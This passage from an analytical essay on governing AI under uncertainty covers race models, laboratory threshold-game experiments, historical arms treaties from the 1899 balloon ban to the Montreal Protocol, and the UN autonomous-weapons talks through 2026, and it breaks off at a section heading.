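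In the simplest case, where m is extremely high, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, and wins. With η at 0.9, the leader can be completely safe if the gap is at least 0.9. A gap of 0.45 lowers its safety to 0.5, and a gap of 0.09 lowers it to 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90%.

Disclosure can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are nearly level and drop almost all precautions. For one set of values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. States that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

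The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built up quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. However, the case does not fit their model well, because they designed it for races to invent something new, and much of the missile race consisted of building more of the same weapon.

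Their account of the atomic bomb fits better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists went on publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought success was predictable. Spending rose steeply and caution declined. Uncertainty about whether more effort will help can thus restrain a race. If governments read steady trends such as METR's doubling times as proof that more spending reliably produces a lead, those trends could make a race more dangerous.

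The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, which seems likely with AI because both rivals would be testing and using their systems. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If neither state knows its capability, η is 0.9, and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses a level of safety 45% lower than if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless the race is so mild that both would have been fully safe anyway.

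Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state refrains from doing so unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it neglects safety for a chance of winning. The shared risk then falls once it catches up, so a close race is not always the most dangerous.

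Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something has become safer. Suppose two states refuse to use an AI weapon with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but would use one with a 10% chance. Research that halves the danger then raises the actual risk from zero to 10%. An agreement to share safety research might also need to limit use.

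These models help show which facts matter, but they can't predict how dangerous a real race will be. Nobody has measured m or η for AI. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states also can't sign an agreement, so it can show what a treaty might prevent but not whether states would sign one.

### Laboratory games with a hidden threshold

Economists have tested how uncertainty affects cooperation by paying people to play games. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Climate negotiations inspired the experiment, but the students heard nothing about climate and saw only poker chips.

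Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every member of the group received 5 cents for each chip anyone bought. But if the group bought fewer chips than the catastrophe threshold, each member lost a large sum.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. If all ten students buy 15 chips, each spends €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each finishes with €16. A student who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each triggers the loss for everyone and finishes with €22.75. Economists call this a coordination game, because each student does better by contributing if they expect the others to contribute too.

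In other versions, a computerised wheel picked the threshold, the loss or both after the students had bought their chips. The threshold could be anything from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, and the loss anything from €10 to €20. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

| Threshold | Loss per person | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average chips bought by the group |
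|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when students didn't know the threshold, but not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. Those who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips. Most also bought fewer than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least what they had pledged.

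An unknown threshold changes what one more chip is worth. The last chip needed to reach a known threshold saves its buyer €15, but when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1, while the group gets €2. The students therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone bought 20 chips, but each student gains by leaving the buying to the others.

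The result about the size of the loss covers only losses large enough to make contributing worthwhile. A student who stops contributing saves €5.25 after giving up the 5-cent payments, so doing one's part pays whenever the loss is above that figure, and the uncertain loss was always at least €10. The students never had to judge whether there would be a serious loss at all, which is what people dispute about AI.

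Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, examined how much uncertainty it takes to make cooperation fail. They kept the loss at €15 and used five ranges for the threshold, testing each on 100 students in ten groups. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges exactly match those of the earlier experiment, so these are apparently the same groups and do not count as a replication.

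| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 (last chip needed) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In theory, cooperation can last only if an expensive chip is worth at least its price to the buyer, which requires a range no wider than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The students' behaviour changed on either side of that line, as the theory predicts. Research that narrows the range from 100 chips to 20 would remove four fifths of the uncertainty and still leave every group facing the loss. Narrowing it further, from 20 to 10, makes cooperation possible but not certain. (The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding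 the loss.)

Players in these games knew the odds of each possible threshold. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) ran a similar game in which some players did not. Every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Uncertainty about the threshold was particularly damaging when players didn't know the odds either. That condition is close to Knight's uncertainty, and it is closer to what governments face over AI than a game with known odds.

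A warning may come only after people have failed to cooperate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 to contribute or keep, and would lose 90% of what was left if the group missed the threshold. In three of the four versions, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. In two of those, players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed, to $84–$156 in one and $108–$132 in the other. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the loss.

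### From students to states, and from climate to AI

Students playing for about €30 are a poor model of states negotiating a treaty. All of them had the same money and faced the same loss, and Barrett and Dannenberg's students made their real decision only once. States differ in size, deal with one another for decades and answer to voters and companies at home. They can also punish one another, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that they do so, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty, so that joining is in a country's interest even if nobody knows the threshold.

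The game's arithmetic applies to states better than its success rates do. The range of uncertainty under which players can still cooperate grows in proportion to the loss they face. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, players would no longer gain by leaving the contributions to others, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The experimenters could hardly test a loss that large with students who had €31 each. A government that expects an AI catastrophe to destroy its country might accept costly limits without knowing where the danger begins. A government that expects moderate damage, or doubts there would be any, has much less reason to accept them.

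Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore probably matters more for AI than it did in the laboratory. The experiments support the narrower claim that people who agree a loss would be serious can cooperate without knowing exactly how serious, as long as they know what they must do to avoid it.

AI also differs from climate change in how a disaster might come about. Countries' emissions cuts add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. With AI, a single state could cause a catastrophe by building a dangerous system, however careful the rest are. Even in the games with a known threshold, two students out of 200 broke their pledges badly enough to make their groups fail. If each of ten states had a 1% chance of doing the same, at least one would do so about 10% of the time.

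The games also left out rivalry. A student who kept her money gained only the 5 cents per chip from the others' restraint, whereas a state that secretly continues to develop AI while its rivals stop could gain power over them. Cooperation on AI could for that reason be harder than the experiments suggest. It could also be easier, because the limits that matter most may need the agreement of only a few leading states.

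Governments may also disagree about what counts as the threshold for catastrophe. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew that a threshold existed, that it would not move, and that they could avoid crossing it by contributing chips. For AI, people still dispute whether there is a single point of danger, and better software can make the same amount of computing power more dangerous than it was a year earlier. A treaty can set a precise limit on computing power, but this doesn't establish where the threshold for catastrophe lies.

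### When a state cannot see what its rival does

A government that wants a rule may still refuse it because it can't tell whether its rival will obey. In the example with the ban, a state with an even chance of leading expects to lose 2 in the race. If it signs and obeys but its rival secretly cheats and takes the lead, it loses 10, so signing is better than racing only if the chance of such cheating is below 20%. If inspectors would catch half of all cheating in time to stop it, the state could sign as long as the chance that its rival tries to cheat is below 40%, even though its view of the ban itself hasn't changed.

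Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to ask when two powers would keep to an AI treaty. They propose special processors in AI chips that could prove how someone had used the chips. In their model, mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth w. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability d if the treaty collapses into a race. If the side that cheats first then wins with probability q, cheating does not pay as long as:

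w × (1 − d) × q < 1

With w at 1.5 and d at 10%, the treaty holds if q, the cheater's chance of winning, is below 0.74. Quick detection keeps q close to one half because the other side can respond before the cheater builds much of a lead. If a cheater could work unnoticed until q reached 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, and the treaty would fail.

The result depends heavily on the assumed values, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, q must stay below 0.56, which leaves very little room for slow detection. They also admit that treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe is unrealistic and can make cheating look less tempting than it is. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

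A state that is ahead is harder to persuade to join. With the values in the main example, a state with an 80% chance of winning would stay out unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer concessions, as in the example of the ban.

Better technology would not remove the problem entirely. If inspectors found one secret data centre, the other side would wonder how many more there were. Chips that physically block forbidden work would be more reassuring, but a state that found a way round them might gain an even larger lead, since its rivals' chips would still block that work. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make some states less willing to sign.

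Verification also conflicts with the veil of uncertainty. Inspectors who can check whether a state is obeying a limit on AI will probably learn how advanced its systems are. If they report this before the states have signed, the leader learns that it is ahead and may lose interest in signing. If they report that the rivals are level and the talks then fail, both sides might cut safety further than they would have without the report, judging by Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Negotiators could avoid both dangers by settling the limits and the inspections together, before either side opens its laboratories. But each government would then have to sign without knowing how far ahead or behind its rival was, which most defence ministries would dislike.

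## Treaties on earlier technologies

Governments have signed several treaties on technologies they barely understood. Records of the negotiations show what delegates argued, but not always their real motives.

### The balloon ban of 1899

Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague in 1899, at the Russian tsar's invitation, to discuss limits on armaments and rules for war. They rejected most of the proposed limits but agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The agreement, *Declaration (IV,1)*, applied only in wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. Any party could withdraw on a year's notice.

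Balloons were poor weapons because nobody could steer them reliably. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), Austria attacked Venice in 1849 with paper balloons carrying explosives, and some of the balloons blew back and exploded over Austrian troops.

Captain Crozier, an American delegate, gave this inaccuracy as the reason for a ban. He argued that bombs dropped from balloons might kill people who had nothing to do with the battle, without helping the attacker. But he thought inventors might solve the problem. According to Holls's *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900), a sub-committee first voted for a perpetual ban, and the full committee then unanimously cut it to five years on Crozier's motion. The limit left governments free to reconsider if the technology improved.

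Historians disagree about Crozier's role. Higgins's *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences* (1909) credits him with a "strenuous attempt" to make the ban permanent. The Lieber Institute contrasts this with Royse's later study of aerial bombardment, which described the American delegation as perhaps the most active opponent of a permanent ban. The evidence favours Royse's account. Crozier's government disliked limits on military inventions, so he had some reason to stress in his own report that he had protected its freedom. But Holls, the delegation's secretary, is unlikely to have been wrong about who proposed the five-year limit.

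The ban may have passed because nobody knew who would gain from bombing, or because balloons were useless. The same governments considered the conference's other proposals within a few weeks, so those proposals help to distinguish between the two explanations.

| Weapon | What delegates knew about it | Result in 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | Too inaccurate to be of much use | Banned for five years |
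| Shells that spread poison gas | None in practical use, effects unknown | Banned with no end date; Britain and the United States did not sign |
| Expanding bullets | Already made for British forces, who thought them effective | Banned with no end date; Britain and the United States did not sign |
| Automatic muskets | Developed, but not yet adopted by any army | No agreement: 9 states for a ban, 6 against, 6 abstaining |
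| New high explosives | Not yet in use | Ban rejected by 12 votes to 9 |

The vote on automatic muskets is the best evidence that the usefulness of a weapon mattered most. The Russian delegate had argued that it was a good moment to stop changing the musket, since the main armies all had much the same one. Conditions were nearly ideal for a veil of uncertainty, because the armies started out equal and nobody could tell who would gain most from the next model. Yet Holls records that Russia was the only great power to vote for the ban. The others would not give up an obvious improvement, even though their rivals could make it too.

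The gas ban is better evidence that states will bind themselves under uncertainty. Captain Mahan, another American delegate, objected that nobody had adequately tested a gas shell. He argued that it might prove decisive in war, or more merciful than existing weapons, so delegates would be voting in ignorance. Most governments accepted the ban anyway, and without a time limit. But it covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas, and it did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War.

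States probably accepted the ban because balloons were useless, and it lasted only five years because the future of balloons was uncertain. Some delegates were willing to give up bombing from the air permanently, but none opposed Crozier's motion in the full committee.

Royse argued more broadly that states restrict a weapon only when it isn't useful enough to keep. Expanding bullets don't fit this thesis well. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, told the conference about a man in India who had walked to hospital after being hit by five ordinary bullets, and insisted that soldiers needed something more effective. Twenty states voted for the ban and two against. But the bullets mattered mainly to Britain, so most of the others gave up little by banning them. Royse's thesis works better if it refers to a weapon's usefulness to the states voting.

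### The renewal of 1907

The balloon ban expired on 4 September 1905, and the next conference did not meet until 1907. By then, engineers had built steerable airships, and aeroplanes were developing quickly. France led in military aviation, Germany had a significant fleet of airships and Russia was building one, while Britain and the United States had almost nothing.

The French delegate, Louis Renault, argued that if an army could lawfully destroy an arsenal with a cannon, it should be free to do so from a balloon. He was unwilling to give up the advantages of new discoveries. The Belgian delegate wanted to renew the ban partly to disprove the charge that states had accepted it in 1899 only because balloons were useless. Of the 44 states at the conference, 27 signed the renewal. Higgins lists France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan among those that did not, and regrets that the charge remained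 unanswered.

Britain had refused the first ban but signed the second, fearing that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. The main positions therefore fit the prediction that states ahead in a technology refuse limits that those behind want. Denmark, Sweden and Paraguay, which also stayed out, are exceptions. Rivalry may also have mattered. In committee, Germany voted for renewal on condition that every state agreed, while France voted against. Germany may have stayed out because it had airships, because France would not be bound, or for both reasons.

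Delegates also changed the end date, accepting a British delegate's suggestion that the renewed ban last until the close of a third peace conference. The First World War broke out first, and the conference never met, so the ban is still formally in force between its remaining parties, which include the United States and China. It has had no practical effect, because the major wars since have involved states outside it. In 1942, the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". A fixed date would at least have forced governments to decide whether they still wanted the ban.

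France had more success with a different kind of rule. The laws of land warfare already prohibited attacks on undefended towns, and the conference accepted without dissent a French proposal to add words covering attack by any means. After newspapers reported that Italian airships had bombed Turkish forces near Tripoli, *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, concluded that the balloon declaration bound neither side, because Italy had not signed it, but that both had to obey the rule on undefended towns.

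A rule about what an army may attack did not become outdated when aeroplanes replaced balloons. It was also less restrictive, since defended towns remained lawful targets, so the leading air powers could accept it without giving up their aircraft.

### Four later cases

Four later technologies differed more widely in their dangers, their uses and the number of states that had them.

| | Nuclear power, 1950s and 1960s | Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1985–1987 | Blinding lasers, 1986–1995 | Synthetic biology, recent years |
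|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious accidents possible, but their likelihood unclear | Ozone loss plausible, its size and cause still debated | Permanent blindness, but no wide use in war | Hard to predict for many uses |
| Benefit | Electricity, which enthusiasts expected to be very cheap | Refrigeration, foams, solvents and sprays | Limited military value | Medicine, farming and conservation, often unproven |
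| Substitutes | Coal, oil, gas and hydropower | Available for some uses, in development for others | Existing weapons | Older genetic engineering, for some uses |
| Leaders | The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union | American and European chemical companies | A few advanced armies | A few industrialised countries and China |
| Agreement | Binding rules on liability; mostly voluntary rules on safety | A framework treaty, then binding cuts | A binding ban | Guidelines and non-binding decisions |

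**Nuclear power** is Rabitz's example of rules that become more binding without changing much in content. In 1978, the International Atomic Energy Agency had only non-binding safety standards. Within a year of the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, states agreed on treaties about reporting accidents and helping the victims, but these did not cover prevention. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety turned existing voluntary provisions into law, but it was vague about closing unsafe reactors and had weak rules on reporting and review.

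The conventions on liability for nuclear accidents, which are on Rabitz's list of treaties, conflict with his view that early rules are soft. They are binding, and states agreed to them in 1960 and 1963, when they had little experience of commercial reactors. One explanation is that the conventions allowed governments to cap what a reactor's operator would have to pay, which made it easier to attract investors. States may therefore accept binding rules early if those rules help an industry to grow.

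Self-interest could also explain why the later safety rules were weak. Rabitz blames lock-in, but he cites the lawyer Menno Kamminga, who blames the nuclear industry's influence. Governments that did not want foreign inspectors in their power stations would also have written much the same treaty. These explanations are hard to separate using a single case, because lock-in makes an industry more powerful, which helps it resist change.

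Rabitz uses **synthetic biology**, the design or re-engineering of living things, as an example of weak early rules. The World Health Organization has issued guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have made non-binding decisions that mostly repeat existing commitments. Countries with little research of their own want access to the technology or protection from its risks. The United States has resisted rules that would weaken its companies' patents or require burdensome risk assessments.

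These responses look weaker if one ignores the treaties that already existed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological weapons however they are made, so it already covered weapons made with synthetic biology when that field emerged. The convention's main weakness, its lack of an inspection system, also long predates synthetic biology. The lack of a new ban is therefore poor evidence that uncertainty prevented one, although uncertainty may help explain the lack of common standards for assessing risk.

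The ozone treaties are the best evidence that states can accept costly, binding rules before the science is settled. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research, monitoring and general protective measures, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

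The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were still debating what had caused the Antarctic ozone loss when governments signed, and the strongest evidence against CFCs became public only afterwards.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators planned for the science to change. The parties had to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, and they could tighten the schedule for a listed chemical through a procedure called adjustment. If they tried and failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided its members accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. An adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment,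 which bound only the states that ratified it. In 1990, the parties agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

Self-interest also helped the Montreal Protocol. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and its producers preferred worldwide limits to stricter rules that applied only to them. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986. European governments with large producers had resisted deep cuts. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, which made joining more attractive for most states.

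CFCs were also easier to regulate than AI, because a small number of companies made them and governments could measure production in tonnes. As in the laboratory games, people could be unsure how large a loss would be and still know what they had to do. An AI treaty could likewise let the parties adjust a limit on computing power, but they would probably have to adjust it more often because software keeps improving.

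The campaign against **blinding lasers** began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban. According to an analysis of early weapons bans hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), governments rejected the proposal for almost a decade as a response to "science fiction". Campaigners could not show what the weapons did to soldiers, so they compared the lasers with the gas that had blinded men in the First World War.

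Uncertainty about the danger fell in early 1995, when two laser weapons capable of blinding people were advertised for sale. This made it harder for governments to dismiss the danger. The US Department of Defense reversed its opposition and cancelled its research programme. Later that year, states adopted a protocol that banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even if these sometimes injured someone's eyes by accident.

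The protocol shows that states can agree to ban a weapon before it is in wide use, and the ICRC presents it as proof that preventive bans work. But armies gave up little and kept the lasers they valued most. The useful period for negotiation may be short, beginning when a danger becomes credible and ending when powerful states come to depend on the technology. If so, waiting for better evidence helped the laser ban but ended most of the great powers' support for the balloon ban.

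### Treaties with an end date

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied time limits across many treaties in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). She started from the idea that governments might refuse a permanent agreement if later events could make it a bad deal for them, but accept one that expires and can then be renegotiated.

Suppose, for example, that an agreement gives two states 5 units of benefit each per year. After some years, a change will shift 8 units from one state to the other, but neither can predict which will lose. If the agreement is permanent, one state will then get 13 and the other −3. If it expires when the change happens, they can negotiate another equal split, and each will get 4 after losing 1 to the negotiations.

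A state that cares only about its average gain prefers the permanent agreement, which is worth 5. A government that could not survive a result of −3 prefers the certain 4 from new talks. But if the change will transfer only 1, the permanent agreement gives each state at least 4, so there is no reason to hold new talks. If new talks reduce each state's gain by 8, both end up with −3, which is no better than losing under the permanent agreement.

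An end date is therefore more attractive when the future is more uncertain and governments are more averse to risk, and less attractive when renegotiation is difficult. Koremenos derived these three predictions from a formal model, and a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security supported them all. The result on uncertainty fits Crozier's motion well.

The finding has two limits. A treaty's text does not record how uncertain its negotiators were, so researchers have to judge this from the subject and the circumstances, and they may disagree. The sample also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it can show how governments design treaties under uncertainty, but not how often uncertainty stops them from agreeing. Koremenos and Rabitz could both be right if uncertainty prevents some treaties and shortens the duration of others.

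The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a time limit can lead to a permanent commitment. The treaty required states without nuclear weapons to renounce them. Some, including Italy, objected to doing so permanently because they could not foresee how technology or their alliances would change. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, therefore provided for a conference to decide its future 25 years after it entered into force. In 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely. By then they had 25 years of experience with how the treaty worked, unlike the parties to the balloon ban, who had mostly seen the weapon improve.

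Treaties also differ in what happens if governments do nothing. The balloon ban ended automatically in 1905, so a state that wanted to keep it had to persuade the others to renew it. The limits in the Montreal Protocol stayed in place until the parties changed them, so a state that wanted weaker limits had to persuade the others to agree. Both designs let governments respond to new evidence, but a sunset clause favours states that want fewer restrictions.

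Adjustment by majority also requires states to give up more control. Whereas a party to the balloon ban knew exactly what it had promised, a party to the Montreal Protocol accepted that others might later tighten its obligations against its will, although it could eventually withdraw. States with much to lose from stricter rules will usually prefer a sunset clause, and may refuse any binding commitment without one.

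### Early rules as templates

An early rule may help later negotiators even if it fails. Some scholars of the laws of war would therefore judge it both by whether it restrains the technology and by what later lawmakers build on it.

Rules on bullets are their best example. In 1868, a group of mostly European states met in St Petersburg and renounced explosive bullets, on the principle that weapons should not cause needless suffering. Britain later developed a bullet that expanded instead of exploding, and argued that the agreement did not cover it. But critics could say that it broke the spirit of the agreement, and the declarations of 1899 cite St Petersburg as their inspiration. Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets in 1907. Chas, in *Against the laws of humanity*, likewise argues that the ban's lasting importance lies in the range of legal instruments that followed it. Campaigners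 against blinding lasers relied on the same principle of needless suffering more than a century after St Petersburg.

The history of bombing is less encouraging. A commission of lawyers drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, drawing on the rules of 1899 and 1907, but governments never adopted them. The League of Nations invoked the draft when it condemned air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated the rules as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings. States did not agree on detailed, binding rules for attacks from the air until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban and three decades after air forces had destroyed many of Europe's and Japan's cities. The early rules may have made the later ones easier to write, but the destruction was surely a stronger motive.

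Rabitz treats the same copying of old rules as a fault. The two views differ mainly over whether the original rule was good. A broad principle, such as the one against needless suffering, can cover weapons its drafters never imagined, while a narrow technical rule may survive long after it has stopped being useful. Negotiators who expect others to copy their work should therefore be more careful with definitions than with numbers, because a later meeting can change a number much more easily.

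The claim about templates is also hard to disprove, because supporters can call an early rule a success if it works and a foundation if it fails but a later rule mentions it. A fair test would compare technologies that had early rules with similar ones that did not, to see which got effective rules sooner, but historians have few such pairs. Neil Renic's project, the subject of a seminar announced by Oxford University, partly does this by comparing six cases of rules made before a weapon was used, early in its use or after long use.

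### How far a few cases can go

A small selection of treaties can support almost any view of how uncertainty affects governance. The ozone treaties suggest that states can act despite uncertainty, synthetic biology suggests that it stops them, and the balloon ban suggests that it makes them cautious about how long they commit themselves. Writers also choose cases for a purpose. Rabitz uses his two cases to illustrate a theory, and the Red Cross cites the laser ban because it wants a similar treaty on autonomous weapons.

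The cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The table of later cases compares them on harm, benefit, substitutes and leaders. Even if each of these had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and four cases could cover at most four of them. CFCs had promising substitutes, a few identifiable producers and a powerful country that favoured limits, any of which might have mattered more than the state of the science.

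Failed negotiations are also easier to overlook than treaties. The Hague conference records are unusually helpful because they include the proposals that delegates rejected. Without the record of the vote on automatic muskets, the balloon ban would look like much better evidence for the veil of uncertainty. Most of the older cases also concern a single kind of weapon, which an army could give up without giving up anything else. Military and civilian uses of AI often depend on the same systems, so nuclear technology may be a closer comparison than balloons or lasers.

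The effect of even an apparently successful treaty is hard to measure. Armies have not widely used blinding lasers since the 1995 protocol against them, but nobody knows how many would have bought them without it.

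## What states have accepted and refused on AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than almost any other use of AI. These weapons can find and attack a target without a person intervening at that moment, although someone may have specified the kind of target beforehand. In an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the debate to a 2013 report by a UN human-rights investigator. States took up the subject in Geneva a year later, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already ban blinding lasers and restrict incendiary weapons. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By late 2026 they still had no binding rules specific to these weapons.

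### A veto for every party

The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. The rule affects even the wording of the group's instructions. The latest, recorded in United Nations (2025), were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. States could therefore work on a text without deciding whether it would become a treaty or a set of guidelines. They spent 30 days in formal meetings on it over three years and adopted the result in early September 2026.

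A review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times). In opposition, Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines (Alabama Public Radio, *Killer robots*).

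Delegates announced a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group will spend two more years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The parties chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the way to a binding instrument is "still open". She is right, but every party can still veto the text and its legal force. The new mandate is closer in length to the one year that campaigners requested in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) than to the five years the United States proposed. Its substance is closer to the American proposal, however,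 because nobody has promised to accept binding rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has no vote in these talks but has considerable influence. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on all others. It points out that in October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee vote.

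The consensus rule makes a state's support for a treaty hard to interpret. A government that expects Russia to block a treaty can support it with little risk of having to obey it. Refusals are more informative, because a state that refuses takes the blame.

The majority has two ways round the veto, neither very promising. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties trigger a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so objectors could probably claim a veto there too. The other way is a separate treaty among willing states, like the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. It could make the weapons less acceptable, but it would leave the leading armies free to build them.

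### Existing law, expected benefits and more time

The main arguments for refusing a treaty have barely changed in six years. The United States made three of them in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a short statement to the talks. It argued that taking advantage of the technology's opportunities "can be as important as minimizing risks", called existing law "a robust and coherent framework", and warned against writing down conclusions that new technology would make obsolete.

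Other states made similar arguments at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations published automatic transcripts of it, which are not official records, under the title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions, but saw "big advantages" in the weapons. In the general debate a day earlier, it had described humanitarian concerns as "very often invented ones". India wanted enough time for further deliberation, and wanted rules that would not impede legitimate research. Singapore called a binding treaty the gold standard, but thought a "premature" one would fall short of that, because it would have little effect without the states that lead in these weapons.

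International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. All sides accept that it applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether these general duties give commanders enough guidance. The law doesn't specify, for instance, how many hours a drone may search for targets before a person has to check on it. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, says that some states also see gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on people and states but not on machines. Austria fears that each country will interpret the existing rules differently.

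The argument from humanitarian benefit is weaker. A machine might identify targets more accurately than a frightened soldier, or hold its fire when he would not, but nobody has shown this in a controlled trial under battlefield conditions, and it is hard to imagine an ethical one. Russia demands convincing arguments from those who expect harm, while treating the benefits as already visible. Here the claim that AI's benefits are more certain than its risks is a negotiating position, and the evidence for the benefits is no better than the evidence for the risks.

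A request for more time is reasonable once, but becomes less persuasive each time a government repeats it. The US State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating. In September 2026 the American delegate said that the group "simply needs more time" on questions such as when an army should review a modified weapon. In den Bosch had warned in March that waiting might mean "you're too late", which is the problem Collingridge's dilemma describes.

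### Two meanings of unpredictable

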